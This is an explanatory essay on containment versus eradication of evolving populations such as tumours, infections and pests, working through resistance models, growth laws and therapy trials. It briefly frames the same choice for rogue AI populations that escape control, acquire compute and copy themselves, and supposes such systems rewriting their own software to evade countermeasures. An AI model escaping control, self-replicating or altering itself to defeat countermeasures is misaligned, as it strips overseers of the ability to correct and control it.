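# Containment versus eradication as responses to evolving threats

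## What containment and eradication mean when the target can evolve

Containment and eradication are two aims in fighting harmful populations such as tumours, infections and crop pests. Eradication means removing every member of the population so that it cannot grow back. Containment means keeping the population at a size its victims can tolerate. If the members could not change, the choice would depend mostly on whether eradication was affordable. But tumour cells, bacteria and insects evolve, and a failed attempt at eradication leaves behind the members that the treatment could not kill.

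Medicine has long leaned towards removal. Hansen, Woods and Read (2017), in *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent When Resistance to It Threatens the Patient*, trace the assumption behind "hit hard" treatment back more than a hundred years for infections and fifty for cancer. Farmers ran into the drawback of resistance early. According to Arizona State University's *From food crops to cancer clinics*, they first had trouble with pesticide-resistant insects about forty years before cancer researchers found resistant tumour cells in the 1940s. The choice between containment and eradication now also arises for rogue AI populations, which are AI systems that run outside anyone's control, obtain computing resources and start more copies.

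### How a treatment selects for resistance

Suppose an infection consists of a billion bacteria, and a thousand of them carry a mutation that makes them resistant to a certain drug. The rest are sensitive, meaning the drug kills them. Before treatment, only one bacterium in a million is resistant, which is far too rare for an ordinary test to detect.

A doctor gives enough of the drug to kill every sensitive bacterium. The infection shrinks by 99.9999 per cent, from a billion bacteria to a thousand, and the patient feels well. But the survivors are all resistant. If they double once a day, they number a billion again after about twenty days, and the drug no longer works. Treatment killed the sensitive bacteria and spared the resistant ones, which passed on their resistance, so the make-up of the population changed even though no individual bacterium did. Biologists call this selection. It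 works the same way on weeds under a herbicide and on tumour cells under chemotherapy.

Killing the sensitive bacteria can also make the resistant ones grow faster, because they have less competition for space and resources. Suppose the patient's body can support at most two billion of these bacteria, a limit called the carrying capacity, and that growth slows in proportion to how much of that capacity is filled. While the billion bacteria were present, the thousand resistant ones grew at half their full speed. Once the drug has killed the sensitive bacteria, the resistant ones grow at close to full speed. This faster growth of resistant types after the sensitive ones are removed is called competitive release. Its strength in a real tumour or infection depends on how much the two types compete, and the example only assumed a level of competition.

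### Resistance that was there before, and resistance that arises later

In the example, the resistant bacteria were present before treatment began, which geneticists call standing variation. Resistance could instead have arisen during treatment, if some sensitive bacteria survived the early doses and one of them produced a resistant mutant when it divided. Geneticists call this *de novo* mutation.

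Killing sensitive cells quickly helps prevent new resistant mutants, because cells that die early can no longer produce resistant descendants. *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens* sums up this reasoning, which goes back at least to Alexander Fleming's 1945 Nobel lecture, as "dead bugs can't evolve". If resistant mutants already exist, killing the sensitive cells faster does nothing to them directly, and may help them spread by removing their competitors.

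Resistance mutations can exist before treatment or arise during it, and sometimes both happen in the same dish. *Resistance of Lung Cancer to EGFR-Specific Kinase Inhibitors* describes an experiment in which Hata and colleagues exposed lung-cancer cells to a targeted drug. Some resistant colonies appeared early, from cells that already carried the resistance mutation, while others grew slowly from cells that acquired it under the drug. In patients the difference is harder to see. The same review mentions people with colorectal cancer whose resistance mutations were undetectable before treatment and detectable five to six months after it. The review attributes this to selection of existing variants, but the first test could not distinguish a mutation below the limit of detection from one that was absent.

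Most theoretical work suggests that standing variation matters more than new mutation. In malaria, for example, a patient's parasites are most numerous when treatment begins, and the drug then cuts their numbers quickly, so most of the chances to mutate come before treatment. The modelling in *Propensity of selecting mutant parasites for the antimalarial drug cabamiquine* reached this result, assuming that the drug does not itself raise the mutation rate. *Evolutionary rescue*, a review of cases in which adaptation saves a population from dying out, reports that conservation biologists and medical researchers separately reached the same conclusion. The review also warns that theorists have analysed a limited set of scenarios and that empirical tests are generally lacking.

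The usual assumption about mutation rates is not always safe. According to *The evolutionary origins of pesticide resistance*, a small number of studies have implicated one family of antibiotics and one of fungicides in causing mutations. Some cells also become resistant without mutating, by switching into a tolerant state when the drug is present. In *A survey of open questions in adaptive therapy*, West, Kim and colleagues describe melanoma cells that became sensitive again during a break from treatment. Treatment partly causes this kind of resistance, so a count of resistant cells taken beforehand would miss it.

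How common resistance is at the start of treatment also depends on past exposure. Huijben, Boampong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lessons from oncology* that most cancer patients begin treatment with tumours the drug has never acted on, so resistant cells, if there are any, are rare. Pesticides and antimalarials have been selecting for resistance for decades, so the relevant genes may already be common before anyone treats the next field or patient.

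### Burden, mutation supply and the cost of resistance

Burden is the size of the harmful population at a given time. *A theoretical analysis of tumour containment* (Viossat and Noble, 2021) simulates a tumour that has ten billion cells when treatment starts, of which about 230,000, or one in 43,000, are resistant. The tumour is then at 0.5% of its carrying capacity of two trillion cells. Viossat and Noble set the lethal burden at 500 billion cells and the largest tolerable burden at 70 billion, which they admit is arbitrary.

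Mutation supply is the number of new resistant variants that a population produces, and it rises with the population's size and with the time it survives. It is the standing objection to containment, which leaves some of the population alive. If one division in ten million yields a resistant cell, a billion cells dividing once will produce about a hundred resistant cells. A thousand cells dividing once will most likely produce none, since the chance of producing one is about one in ten thousand. A population held at a billion cells for fifty rounds of division will produce about five thousand. Strictly, the supply depends on the number of divisions rather than the number of cells. In the model of Hansen and colleagues, it is proportional to how fast the sensitive cells replicate, and a crowded population replicates more slowly.

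The cost of resistance is how much less a resistant type grows than a sensitive one when the countermeasure is absent. A cell that uses energy to pump a drug out has less energy for dividing, which is a handicap when there is no drug. Viossat and Noble distinguish slower growth in general, a lower carrying capacity, and a particular weakness when sensitive cells are nearby, which have quite different consequences for treatment. Studies do not always find a cost. West and colleagues cite one study that found a cost in cell culture and in mice, and another in which cells resistant to the lung-cancer drug alectinib outgrew their sensitive ancestors when the two shared a dish.

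### What counts as success

*Towards the endgame and beyond* reserves "eradication" for a permanent, worldwide reduction of an infection to zero through deliberate effort, with no further risk of reintroduction. Reducing it to zero within one region is "elimination", which may require continued work to keep the infection from coming back. Reducing a disease to a locally acceptable level with ongoing measures is "control", the closest public-health term to containment. "Elimination as a public health problem", however, does not mean zero cases; for leprosy it has meant fewer than one case in 10,000 people. *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases*, a review of official targets, found that goals of this kind match the definition of control.

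Containment aims to delay treatment failure for as long as possible. Hansen and colleagues define failure as the total density of the infection exceeding an acceptable burden, below which doctors can regard the patient as healthy or the disease as managed. In the cases they mainly study, treatment always fails eventually. Viossat and Noble use three measures: the time until the tumour exceeds its size at the start of treatment, the time until it exceeds the largest tolerable size, and the time until it reaches a lethal size. If a doctor lets a tumour grow to the tolerable limit and then holds it there, treatment fails immediately by the first measure, but in their analysis no other plan keeps the tumour under that limit for longer. A claim that containment "works better" therefore means little unless it specifies the measure.

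The alternative to containment in these comparisons is usually a treatment that may or may not achieve eradication. Hansen and colleagues compare containment with "aggressive treatment", which removes all the sensitive cells as fast as possible. If no resistant cells exist, this clears the disease, and they say that aggressive treatment is obviously right wherever it reliably does so. If some cells are fully resistant, it cannot eradicate the disease at any dose. In cancer medicine, the equivalent is the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose that patients can bear, given continuously. *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, a primer for clinicians, notes that this remains the recommended standard in many metastatic settings and has produced substantial gains in survival, but argues that it may be a poor choice where resistant cells are already present and a cure is out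 of reach. The alternative under trial there is adaptive therapy, in which doctors lower or pause the drug as the tumour responds, so that sensitive cells survive and compete with resistant ones.

Farmers similarly plant crops that deliver a high dose of pesticide and leave part of the field untreated as a refuge, which reduces selection for resistance. Huijben and colleagues group this practice with adaptive therapy because both aim for less than complete removal and use only as much chemical as the result requires.

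### Two meanings of "containment"

People who respond to computer break-ins use "containment" to mean something close to the opposite. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as "preventing the expansion of an incident", and gives the examples of quarantining malicious software, moving an infected machine to a separate network and halting an infected program. Eradication comes afterwards, when responders delete the malicious software, disable the accounts that the intruder took over and deal with the weaknesses that let the intruder in.

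An oncologist who contains a tumour leaves part of it alive on purpose, perhaps for years. A security team that contains an intrusion is preparing to remove it and regards delay as a hazard. Security teams sometimes steer an intruder into a monitored decoy system to gather evidence, but Nelson and colleagues warn that even this can be dangerous, since the intruder may use the time to gain wider access or break into other systems. In a plan for rogue AI, "containment" could mean either approach. "Isolation" is a better word for the security team's version, which means cutting a threat off from places to spread, usually as a first step towards removing it. From here on, "containment" means only tolerating a surviving population.

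### Four questions on which the choice turns

Containment relies on sensitive members of a population slowing the resistant ones by using up oxygen, sugar, space or other resources both need. Viossat and Noble suggest measuring this directly by removing the sensitive cells and seeing whether, and by how much, the resistant cells grow faster. Tumour cells may not always compete, however, as West and colleagues note that experiments in cell culture and in mice have also found types that help one another or live at one another's expense.

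Eradication can fail because some members of the population resist removal or because responders can't find them. Nelson and colleagues caution that a superficial search can lead responders to underestimate an incident, which then continues indefinitely on unmonitored machines. But responders don't always have to remove every member. Some populations depend on cooperation among their members, and they shrink when they are below a critical size and grow when they are above it. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. Reducing such a population below its critical size would be enough to eradicate it, but responders would need to establish case by case whether a given threat has such a threshold.

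Containing a threat at an acceptable burden assumes that such a burden exists, which Hansen and colleagues explicitly postulate. Even a tumour that stays the same size may do damage. Viossat and Noble list the risks that it will seed new tumours elsewhere, cause wasting, or give rise to more aggressive cells, and they weigh these against the reduced harm from drugs under containment. The balance could be very different for other threats, especially where a few survivors can do as much damage as many.

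*Can the population redesign itself?* In the models above, a fixed share of offspring become resistant by chance, and the treatment doesn't steer the mutations. Real organisms already depart from these models. Bacteria pass resistance genes to one another, sometimes across species, and pests that reproduce sexually can combine resistance traits that arose in different lineages. AI systems that could rewrite their own software would depart much further, because they could change deliberately in response to a countermeasure, and one copy could pass the change to the others within hours.

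## The case for containment through competition

If some cells in a tumour are fully resistant to a drug, no dose of that drug will remove them. Viossat and Noble argue that sensitive cells can still slow them by taking up the space and nutrients they need. Killing every sensitive cell removes that check, so proponents of containment advise keeping as many sensitive cells alive as the patient can safely carry.

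Cancer researchers were exploring the idea by 1992, when Martin and colleagues modelled competing sensitive and resistant tumour cells and found that reduced doses could extend survival. Robert Gatenby and colleagues coined the term adaptive therapy in 2009. As West and colleagues recount, Gatenby's group postulated that resistant cells are less fit than sensitive ones without the drug, and that doctors could exploit the difference. A pause in treatment would then let the sensitive cells grow back and crowd the resistant ones.

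Andrew Read, Troy Day and Silvie Huijben made a similar case for infections in 2011. They disputed the orthodox view that the best way to prevent resistance is to clear an infection as fast and as thoroughly as possible, and wanted doctors to impose no more selection than necessary. Read later worked with Hansen and colleagues on their 2017 analysis of the conditions under which containment does better. He gave the motive for it in ecancer's *Mathematical analysis of best therapy choice*: "People die when their infections or tumours become drug resistant".

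Gatenby's version relies on resistance reducing fitness. Competition alone is enough to delay failure even without that reduction, but the length of the delay varies enormously.

### How competitive release unfolds

The bacteria described earlier filled half of their carrying capacity, so removing the sensitive ones could at most double the growth of the rest. A hypothetical tumour fills 90 per cent of its capacity and has one resistant cell for every 999 sensitive ones. If crowding slows growth in the same way, both types of cell multiply at a tenth of the speed they would reach with unlimited room. A drug that kills all the sensitive cells shrinks the tumour a thousandfold, to 0.09 per cent of capacity, and the patient goes into remission.

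The resistant cells now multiply ten times as fast as before. After growing a hundredfold, they still fill only 9 per cent of capacity and grow at 91 per cent of full speed. They begin to hinder one another only when the tumour is nearly back to its old size and every cell in it is resistant. *Ensemble Optimal Control for Managing Drug Resistance in Cancer Therapies* (2026) describes the clinical result as a quick and dramatic shrinking, followed by a partial or total regression whose length depends on how fast the resistant cells multiply.

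Under containment, the doctor gives only enough of the drug to cancel the tumour's growth. The tumour stays at 90 per cent of capacity, and the resistant cells multiply at a tenth of full speed. Because the drug kills only sensitive cells and each death makes room for a resistant cell, the resistant cells still take over in the end, but it takes them much longer.

### The two-type model

A pair of equations is enough to work out how much longer. Let S be the number of sensitive cells, R the number of resistant cells and K the carrying capacity that they share:

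dS/dt = rS(1 − (S + R)/K) − kS

dR/dt = rR(1 − (S + R)/K)

Here r is the growth rate of a cell with unlimited room, and k is the rate at which the drug kills sensitive cells. The doctor sets k through the dose. The drug term appears only in the first equation. Both types have the same r, so resistance does not lower a cell's growth rate in this model, and sensitive cells crowd resistant cells as much as resistant cells crowd each other.

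Suppose that the tumour has just reached its tolerated size, N∗, when treatment begins, and that R₀ of its cells are resistant. Under containment the doctor adjusts k so that S + R stays equal to N∗. The bracket in the second equation is then a constant, 1 − N∗/K, and the resistant cells grow exponentially at the rate r(1 − N∗/K). Containment fails when they number N∗, since no sensitive cells remain at that point and the drug has nothing left to kill. The time this takes is

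ln(N∗/R₀) / [r(1 − N∗/K)]

Now suppose that the doctor removes every sensitive cell at the start. With S = 0 the second equation becomes the ordinary logistic equation, dR/dt = rR(1 − R/K). Rearranging it gives dt = dR / [rR(1 − R/K)], and integrating from R₀ to N∗ gives

(1/r) [ln(N∗/R₀) + ln((1 − R₀/K)/(1 − N∗/K))]

Both results contain the term ln(N∗/R₀), which is the time, in units of 1/r, that the resistant cells would need to grow from R₀ to N∗ without crowding. After removal, crowding adds only a second logarithm, which stays small unless N∗ is close to K. Under containment, crowding slows the resistant cells throughout their growth, because the tumour is full-sized from the start.

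The table gives the times in units of 1/r for a tumour in which one cell in a thousand is resistant at the start.

| Tolerated size as a share of capacity (N∗/K) | Containment | Removal of all sensitive cells | Containment lasts longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 13.8 | 7.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 69 | 9.2 | 7.5 |

If the cells would double every thirty days with unlimited room, 1/r is about 43 days. Containing the tumour at a tenth of capacity then controls it for about one month longer than removal does, and containing it at half of capacity adds about nine months. At nine tenths, containment lasts a little over eight years, compared with thirteen months after removal.

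So the gain is large only when the tumour is near capacity. When the tumour is small, the proportional gain is slightly less than the share of capacity it fills. This is a problem for containment, because the patient may not be able to tolerate a burden near capacity. In the tumour that Viossat and Noble simulate, the largest tolerable burden is 3.5 per cent of capacity and the lethal burden is 25 per cent. If that tumour grew logistically, containing it at the tolerable limit would work for only about 3 per cent longer than removing it.

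### How much depends on the law of growth

Viossat and Noble nevertheless find substantial gains because their simulations use a different growth law, the Gompertz model. In this model, growth per cell is proportional to ln(K/N), where N is the total number of cells and K is the carrying capacity. A logistic tumour at 0.5 per cent of capacity grows almost as if it had unlimited room. In a Gompertz tumour, growth per cell falls with every tenfold increase in size, even when the tumour is small, so cells compete long before they run out of room. Removing the sensitive cells from the simulated tumour makes the resistant ones grow about three times as fast, even though the tumour started at only 0.5 per cent of capacity.

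For this growth law, Viossat and Noble derive an expression for the advantage of containment. If the doctor can hold the tumour at its starting size, N₀, until the last sensitive cell is gone, the tumour takes x/ln(1 + x) times as long to outgrow that size as it would after instant removal of the sensitive cells, where x = ln(N₀/R₀)/ln(K/N₀). Their parameters give x ≈ 2, with times of 340 days under containment and 186 days after removal, an advantage of 83 per cent. With the same cell counts, the logistic formulas give an advantage of about half of one per cent. A logistic model fitted to the same tumour might need a smaller capacity, but even with the capacity cut to the lethal burden, the advantage would be under 2 per cent.

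In this expression, the advantage of containment grows with x, so it is larger when resistant cells are rare at the start and when the tumour is large relative to its capacity. When resistant cells are rare, aggressive treatment shrinks the tumour drastically and leaves the few survivors almost unlimited room to grow. Slower growth lengthens both times by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same but containment gains more days.

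All of this assumes that the drug can kill sensitive cells as fast as the doctor likes. A more realistic version of the simulation caps the dose at twice the amount that would keep a fully sensitive tumour at a constant size. The tumour then exceeds each of three sizes after the following numbers of days.

| Treatment | Starting size | Largest tolerable size | Lethal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 77 | 226 |
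| Maximum tolerated dose | 236 | 314 | 463 |
| Containment at the starting size | 318 | 418 | 568 |
| Containment at the largest tolerable size | 0 | 580 | 767 |

With the dose capped, containment at the starting size ends when half the cells are resistant, because the dose needed to offset their growth has doubled by then. Containment ends only 22 days earlier than it would with an unlimited dose. The cap extends treatment at the maximum tolerated dose from 186 days to 236, because some sensitive cells survive and keep competing with the resistant ones.

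Viossat and Noble cite evidence that the Gompertz law describes tumour growth better than the logistic law does, and they note that a third law, von Bertalanffy's, gives even larger gains from containment. But a law can fit a tumour's total size without showing how strongly one type of cell suppresses another, and they admit that these interactions remain poorly characterised. The location of resistant cells also matters. According to West and colleagues, a tumour that grows mainly at its edge may, without treatment, trap rare resistant cells in its interior, but not if those cells are at the boundary.

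### What Viossat and Noble prove

The central result holds for any growth law, but it rests on four main assumptions about a tumour with two types of cell. Sensitive cells grow when untreated, and more of the drug slows their growth. The drug has no effect on resistant cells. Adding sensitive cells never speeds up the growth of resistant ones. Mutations that arise after treatment begins are too few to matter.

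Under these conditions, no treatment keeps a tumour from exceeding a given size for longer than ideal containment, in which the doctor lets the tumour grow to exactly that size and holds it there until the last sensitive cell is gone. Removing all the sensitive cells at once gives the shortest delay of any treatment that eliminates them before the tumour exceeds that size.

The more sensitive cells a tumour contains, the longer its resistant population takes to grow from 1,000 cells to 1,001. If the tumour may not exceed N∗ cells and 1,000 of them are resistant, it can hold at most N∗ − 1,000 sensitive cells, and containment at N∗ keeps exactly that many alive. At every later step, containment likewise keeps as many sensitive cells alive as the limit allows. Each step therefore takes as long as possible, which maximises the total time the resistant population takes to reach N∗.

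The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that sensitive cells slow resistant ones. Viossat and Noble note that if the two types do not compete, or if the tumour grows faster per cell as it gets larger, containment is likely to do worse than the maximum tolerated dose. They add that if the resistant cells are only partly resistant, the drug can attack them directly, and it may be better to switch to the full dose before a low dose fails. West and colleagues describe models in which cells cooperate, producing an Allee effect. In these models, aggressive treatment can push the tumour below its critical size, while adaptive therapy eases treatment too early and can fail almost as soon as no treatment.

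The maximum tolerated dose is clearly better for shrinking a tumour quickly. In theory, survival would be longest if the doctor held the tumour just below the lethal size. Viossat and Noble call that extremely dangerous, since nobody knows the lethal size exactly and too high a guess kills the patient. They would begin trials by holding the tumour at its starting size or another fairly low one.

The 2021 proofs had a technical gap concerning chemotherapy. Many chemotherapy drugs kill dividing cells, and fewer cells divide in a crowded tumour, so extra resistant cells can shield sensitive ones from the drug. Models with this feature are named after Larry Norton and Richard Simon, who proposed it in 1977. These models violate a condition that Viossat and Noble needed for some of their comparisons between treatments. Their own Gompertz simulations also violate it.

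Alvarez and Viossat (2022), in *Tumor containment for Norton-Simon models*, closed the gap by comparing tumour sizes under two treatments when the resistant population reaches the same number, rather than on the same day. If one treatment always leaves a larger tumour at that point, the resistant population grows more slowly under it at each number of resistant cells. The maximum tolerated dose therefore produces at least as many resistant cells at every moment as any other treatment within the dose limit. Containment produces the fewest of any treatment that goes to full dose once the tumour exceeds the size limit.

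Their version also allows sensitive cells to mutate into resistant ones, provided that each extra sensitive cell slows the resistant population more through competition than it adds through mutation. For Gompertz tumours with the usual parameters, this holds at any detectable size, so long as resistance has little or no fitness cost. With logistic growth across the whole tumour, it holds at the start of treatment only if the tumour fills at least about 4 per cent of its capacity, so the argument is again weakest for small logistic tumours. Alvarez and Viossat do not claim to have settled the matter in favour of containment. They point out, for instance, that assuming death occurs at one critical size makes containment look better, and that the ranking can reverse if the risk of death rises steadily with tumour size.

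### Whether resistance has to carry a cost

Containment still did better in the worked example, even though both types had the same growth rate. Viossat and Noble stress this point because many proponents of adaptive therapy have treated a cost of resistance as essential. Trials therefore need not be restricted to cancers in which researchers have measured such a cost.

If resistance weakens cells, containment can still become more attractive, depending on the kind of weakness. If resistant cells grow at half the speed, both times in the worked example double and their ratio stays the same. Containment benefits most if resistant cells are especially weak in the presence of sensitive cells. In the model, this means replacing S + R in the equation for resistant cells with R + βS, where β is the number of resistant cells that would crowd a resistant cell as much as one sensitive cell does. A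 β above 1 lengthens containment because it slows resistant cells while sensitive cells are present, but it has no effect once the sensitive cells are gone.

Containment could last indefinitely if β were large enough. Resistant cells would have to decline whenever they are rare in a tumour of tolerable size, which requires β to exceed the ratio of their carrying capacity to the tolerable size. In Viossat and Noble's tumour that ratio is nearly 29 if resistant cells have the same capacity as sensitive ones, so one sensitive cell would have to hinder a resistant cell about as much as 29 resistant cells do. That seems a demanding condition, and Viossat and Noble conclude that indefinite containment is possible only where sensitive cells greatly impair resistant ones.

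When resistance makes cells less fit without the drug, sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones during a pause in treatment, so the resistant share of the tumour falls. Some enthusiasts have hoped that repeated cycles of treatment and pauses might keep the tumour's make-up stable indefinitely. Viossat and Noble explain that if the number of resistant cells rises during treatment, that number, and not only their share, has to fall during the pause, or each cycle will start with more of them than the last. Most published models of adaptive therapy do not meet that condition.

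The case for containment can even weaken if resistant cells grow more slowly than sensitive ones. Fewer resistant cells are then present at the start of treatment, so new mutants make up a larger share of them and sparing sensitive cells becomes riskier. With their standard Gompertz parameters, Alvarez and Viossat cannot prove that containment is better when resistant cells grow at less than about 81 per cent of the speed of sensitive ones. They add that this does not show containment is worse, and that earlier analysis suggests mutation could make the maximum tolerated dose only marginally better.

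The two-type model may overstate the prospects for lifelong containment. Thomsen and Dubbeldam (2025), in *Controllability in a Class of Cancer Therapy Models with Co-Evolving Resistance*, replaced the two types with a population whose average resistance can take any value. The average drifts towards whatever level gives the fastest growth at the current dose, and a higher dose raises that level. They prove that, where a cure is out of reach, a doctor who varies the dose within tolerable limits can hold the tumour indefinitely only in regions around its steady states at those doses. From anywhere else, the tumour escapes in a finite time. Lifelong containment would therefore need one of these regions to lie at a tumour size the patient can live with. In one of their examples, resistance does not slow growth, and the population does best at a high level of resistance where the drug hardly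 affects it. A doctor could delay that outcome but could do little to prevent it.

### Skipping doses, lowering doses and when to pause

Doctors have two main ways to contain a tumour. In dose skipping, the doctor gives the full dose until the tumour has shrunk by a set amount, often half, then stops until it has grown back to its original size, and repeats the cycle. In dose modulation, the doctor raises or lowers the dose at regular intervals according to how the tumour has responded. Older intermittent schedules instead give every patient breaks of the same fixed length.

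On the theory above, modulation ought to be slightly better, because it keeps the tumour constantly at the upper limit, while skipping lets it fall well below. Alvarez and Viossat prove that skipping between two sizes produces a resistant population between those produced by steady containment at each size. But the difference is small. In Viossat and Noble's capped simulation, steady containment at the starting size holds the tumour there for 318 days and keeps it below the lethal size for 568. Skipping between half the starting size and the full size gives 317 and 547 days. If treatment resumes at the same point but stops after a fall of only 20 per cent, the figures are 325 and 561.

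Practical differences may matter more. When West and colleagues wrote their survey, researchers had tried both dose skipping and dose modulation in experiments, but only dose skipping had reached patients. Modulation may have an advantage that the equations leave out. In mice, researchers kept tumours stable with progressively lower doses, possibly because a tumour of steady size keeps better blood vessels, which deliver the drug more evenly.

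A constant low dose looks simpler than either method, and at the right level it works nearly as well. In the same simulation, the best constant dose keeps the tumour from outgrowing its starting size for 303 days. But the right dose depends on how sensitive the patient's tumour is, which doctors usually don't know in advance, and a dose slightly too high or too low can work much less well. Adaptive schedules avoid this problem by adjusting treatment to the tumour's response, so the doctor needs some measure of the tumour's size but doesn't have to know how many cells are resistant or why.

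The proofs assume that the doctor measures the tumour continuously, but a patient may come in only once a month. Gallagher, Strobl and colleagues (2025), in *Deriving Optimal Treatment Timing for Adaptive Therapy*, studied this problem using a version of the two-type logistic model. They first replaced the usual rule, which waits for the tumour to halve before pausing treatment, with a single threshold above which the tumour is treated and below which treatment pauses. This keeps the tumour larger on average and delays progression, which they define as growth to 20 per cent above the starting size. A higher threshold delays progression further, up to a point.

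The threshold is too high if the sensitive cells can grow from just below it to past the limit between two visits. Gallagher and colleagues call such growth premature progression, because the tumour would still have responded to the drug if it had been checked sooner. In one simulation, with parameters chosen to make the effect visible, lengthening the gap between appointments from 26 to 29 days made a successful schedule fail in its first cycle. The best threshold is therefore the size from which an untreated tumour would reach the limit in exactly one appointment interval. It is lower for fast-growing tumours and infrequent visits, so it varies from patient to patient. It can also change during treatment, as it does in a model where competition between sensitive and resistant cells weakens over the years.

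Side effects can also force pauses in treatment, regardless of how the tumour is responding. *Delaying cancer progression by integrating toxicity constraints* (2026) includes these pauses in a model of adaptive therapy. Whether they help or hurt depends mainly on how strongly drug-sensitive and resistant cells compete and how fast the resistant cells grow.

Even a well-chosen threshold may not be enough to make containment the better option. In *Conditional Success of Adaptive Therapy*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the tumour size at which dose skipping pauses treatment, again using a logistic model with two competing types. When they set this threshold very low, the tumour never shrank enough to trigger a pause, so the treatment was equivalent to the maximum tolerated dose. Raising the threshold slowed the shift towards resistance, but its effect on the time to progression depended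 on the tumour's initial state. Some tumours did better under adaptive therapy at every threshold, and others only within a certain range. A third group, typically tumours with a low initial burden, did worse under adaptive therapy than under the maximum tolerated dose at every threshold.

This does not contradict Viossat and Noble's theorem, in which the doctor can give an unlimited dose. A real drug takes time to kill sensitive cells, and the likely explanation is that the surviving ones still add to the tumour's size, even where they barely slow the resistant cells. At the growth and kill rates that Sun and colleagues use, a full dose stops shrinking a small tumour once about 40 per cent of its cells are resistant. Under adaptive therapy the tumour is still near its original size at that point, so it soon crosses the line for progression. Under continuous treatment it has already shrunk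 to a small remnant, and the resistant cells have to regrow nearly the whole tumour by themselves.

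## The case for leaving no survivors

The theorems that favour containment assume the tumour already contains fully resistant cells. If it contains none, the drug can kill every cell, leaving nothing to evolve resistance. Smallpox, for example, can no longer evolve drug resistance in patients because it has been eradicated. A contained population keeps dividing, and each division is another chance for a resistant mutant to appear. Supporters of eradication therefore argue that the best time to attempt a cure is before one appears, and that containment wastes this opportunity.

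### The chance that no cell is resistant

Suppose that a tumour has grown from one cell to a billion, that no cell died along the way, and that one division in a hundred million produces a mutant resistant to the drug. Call the number of cells N and the mutation rate u, so that N = 10⁹ and u = 10⁻⁸. Growing to a billion cells takes about a billion divisions, so about uN = 10 resistant mutants should have arisen. Each division is an independent chance, so the actual number follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of ten, and the probability that it is zero is

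exp(−uN) = exp(−10) ≈ 0.000045

The chance that the tumour contains no resistant mutant is about 0.005 per cent, so this drug on its own will almost certainly fail. If the doctor had found the tumour at a hundred million cells, the chance would have been 37 per cent, and at ten million it would have been 90 per cent. According to *Treatment of evolving cancers will require dynamic decision support*, the cancer researchers Goldie and Coldman showed in the 1980s that the chance of resistance rises rapidly as a tumour grows, and concluded that doctors should treat as early and as aggressively as possible.

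The chance that a bacterial population contains a resistant mutant depends heavily on the drug. For the bacteria that cause tuberculosis, *Comparative fitness analysis of D-cycloserine resistant mutants* gives mutation rates of 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ per division for resistance to isoniazid and 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ for rifampicin, the two most commonly used drugs. For D-cycloserine, the rate is only around 10⁻¹¹, so a billion bacteria would have about a 99 per cent chance of containing no resistant mutant. The rate may be low because D-cycloserine attacks two targets that the bacterium needs, or because few mutations can confer resistance.

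Cells in real tumours die as well as divide, but the formula still works. *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy* (Bozic, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) models tumours whose cells die almost as fast as they divide. A single cell in such a tumour has only a one in 14 chance of founding a lasting lineage, because the rest die out by chance. The tumour needs 14 times as many divisions to reach a given size and so produces 14 times as many mutants, but only one in 14 of them founds a lasting lineage. The two effects cancel, so the chance that no lasting resistant lineage arose before treatment is still exp(−uN).

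The formula counts lineages rather than cells. Mutants that arise early have time to multiply, so in the example without cell death, the ten lineages contain on average about 200 resistant cells in total.

### How survivors add to the supply

New mutants can also arise during treatment, because sensitive cells go on dividing while the drug reduces their number. If the drug works by killing cells, the formula of Bozic and colleagues for this stage simplifies to

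uN × g/h

where g is the rate at which the tumour grew before treatment and h is the rate at which it shrinks under the drug. This is the expected number of additional resistant lineages that last. Bozic and colleagues estimated both rates from melanoma patients taking the drug vemurafenib. Tumours grew by about 1 per cent a day before treatment, and the median tumour then shrank by 3 per cent a day, so treatment adds a third as many resistant lineages as had already arisen. For tumours that shrink by only 1 per cent a day, it adds as many again. At 7 per cent a day, it adds only a seventh.

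This is a good argument for hitting hard, and it also shows the problem with containment. Holding a tumour at a constant size sets h to zero, and the expected number of new resistant lineages then grows without limit.

Bozic and colleagues leave competition out of their model. In a crowded tumour, resistant mutants grow more slowly and a larger share of them die out by chance, so fewer become established. But the number that become established reaches zero only if resistant cells decline when rare. The two-type model showed how strongly sensitive cells would have to suppress them for that to happen.

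### Two drugs at once

A cell that resists one drug can still be vulnerable to another. If resistance to each drug arises independently with probability u = 10⁻⁸ per division, the chance of acquiring both mutations in one division is u², or 10⁻¹⁶. The expected number of doubly resistant mutants among N = 10⁹ cells is then u²N = 10⁻⁷, compared with ten mutants resistant to a single drug.

The quick estimate is too optimistic, because a cell can acquire the two mutations at different times. By the time the tumour reaches a billion cells, it contains about 200 cells resistant to the first drug and 200 resistant to the second. Each of these had a 10⁻⁸ chance of acquiring the other mutation when it was born, so the expected number of doubly resistant mutants is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. This is 40 times the quick estimate, but still only about one tumour in 250,000 would contain such a mutant.

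The error can be larger in real infections. Earlier estimates put the chance that a tuberculosis patient has bacteria resistant to both isoniazid and rifampicin before treatment at about one in ten million. Colijn, Cohen and colleagues (2011), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Multiple Drug Resistance in Tuberculosis before and during Therapy*, put it at between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. They allowed for mutations in succession and for the many bacteria that the immune system kills. Because of those deaths, an infection has gone through more divisions than a laboratory culture of the same size.

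The calculation also assumes that no single mutation protects against both drugs. Bozic and colleagues tested how much this matters by counting the visible metastases of 22 patients with pancreatic, colorectal or skin cancer and calculating the chance that treatment would fail to eradicate all of them. They assumed that 50 mutations could cause resistance to each drug. The table shows the results for five patients.

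| Cancer cells in the patient | Failure with one drug | Failure with two drugs, one shared resistance mutation | Failure with two drugs, no shared mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 billion | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| 41 billion | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| 18 billion | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| 1.6 billion | 100% | 88% | 0.2% |
| 850 million | 100% | 68% | 0.1% |

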